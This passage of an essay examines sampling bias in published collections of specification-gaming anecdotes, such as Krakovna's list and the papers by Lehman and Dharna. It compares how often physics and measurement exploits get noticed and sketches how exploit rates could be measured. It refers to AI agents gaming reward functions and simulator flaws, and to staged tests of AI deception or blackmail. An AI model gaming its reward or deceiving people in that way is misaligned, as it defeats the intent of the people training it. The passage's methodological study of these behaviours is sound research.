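Lehman and colleagues call their selection of 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen anecdote became a co-author, so contributors had a reason to send in their most striking stories. Even the full set of 90 can't show how often surprises occur, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised, but their conclusion already calls surprise common. That may well be right, but the evidence for it is the testimony of the more than 50 researchers whose experience the paper draws on.

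Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat a surprise as an obstacle, fix the fault, and then report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. Many exploits have therefore probably gone unrecorded. The collections overrepresent entertaining cases and omit an unknown number of ordinary ones, and these two distortions don't necessarily cancel out.

The 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues present are also curated. They include triumphs such as Move 37 as well as exploits, and 16 are newly documented. The collection mostly excludes staged tests of whether an AI system will deceive or blackmail people, because it is about behaviour that surprised researchers who were studying something else. This makes the cases more convincing as accidents, though not representative.

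*Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced Krakovna's list, says that she merged several existing lists and invited readers to submit more examples. She accepted only clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. A burst of attention later brought new submissions, so the list's growth partly reflects publicity. By 2020 it held about 60 examples. These can't simply be added to the examples in the other two collections, because the boat race, the hovering hand and several other cases appear in more than one, and some people worked on more than one collection.

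Comparing the number of physics exploits with the number of measurement exploits would be no more informative. If N is the true number of exploits of each kind and q is the chance that somebody notices one and reports it, the ratio in a collection will be roughly

$$
\frac{N_{\text{physics}} \times q_{\text{physics}}}{N_{\text{measurement}} \times q_{\text{measurement}}}
$$

A creature that shoots into the air is easy to notice and makes a good story. A policy that games a slightly wrong score may look competent, and a researcher who does notice may adjust the reward without reporting the exploit. Suppose there were 100 physics exploits and 1,000 measurement exploits, and researchers reported 20% of the first and 1% of the second. A collection of these reports would contain 20 physics exploits and 10 measurement exploits, even though measurement exploits were ten times as common.

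To estimate how often exploits occur, researchers would have to choose a set of training projects before knowing the results, inspect the final policy from each, and count both those with exploits and those without. The Terminal Wrench dataset comes closest, since it began with a fixed set of tasks, but its developers told the agents to look for exploits. For robots, researchers would also have to record how each policy was trained, because training in a simulator and training on the physical robot give a policy different opportunities to find flaws.
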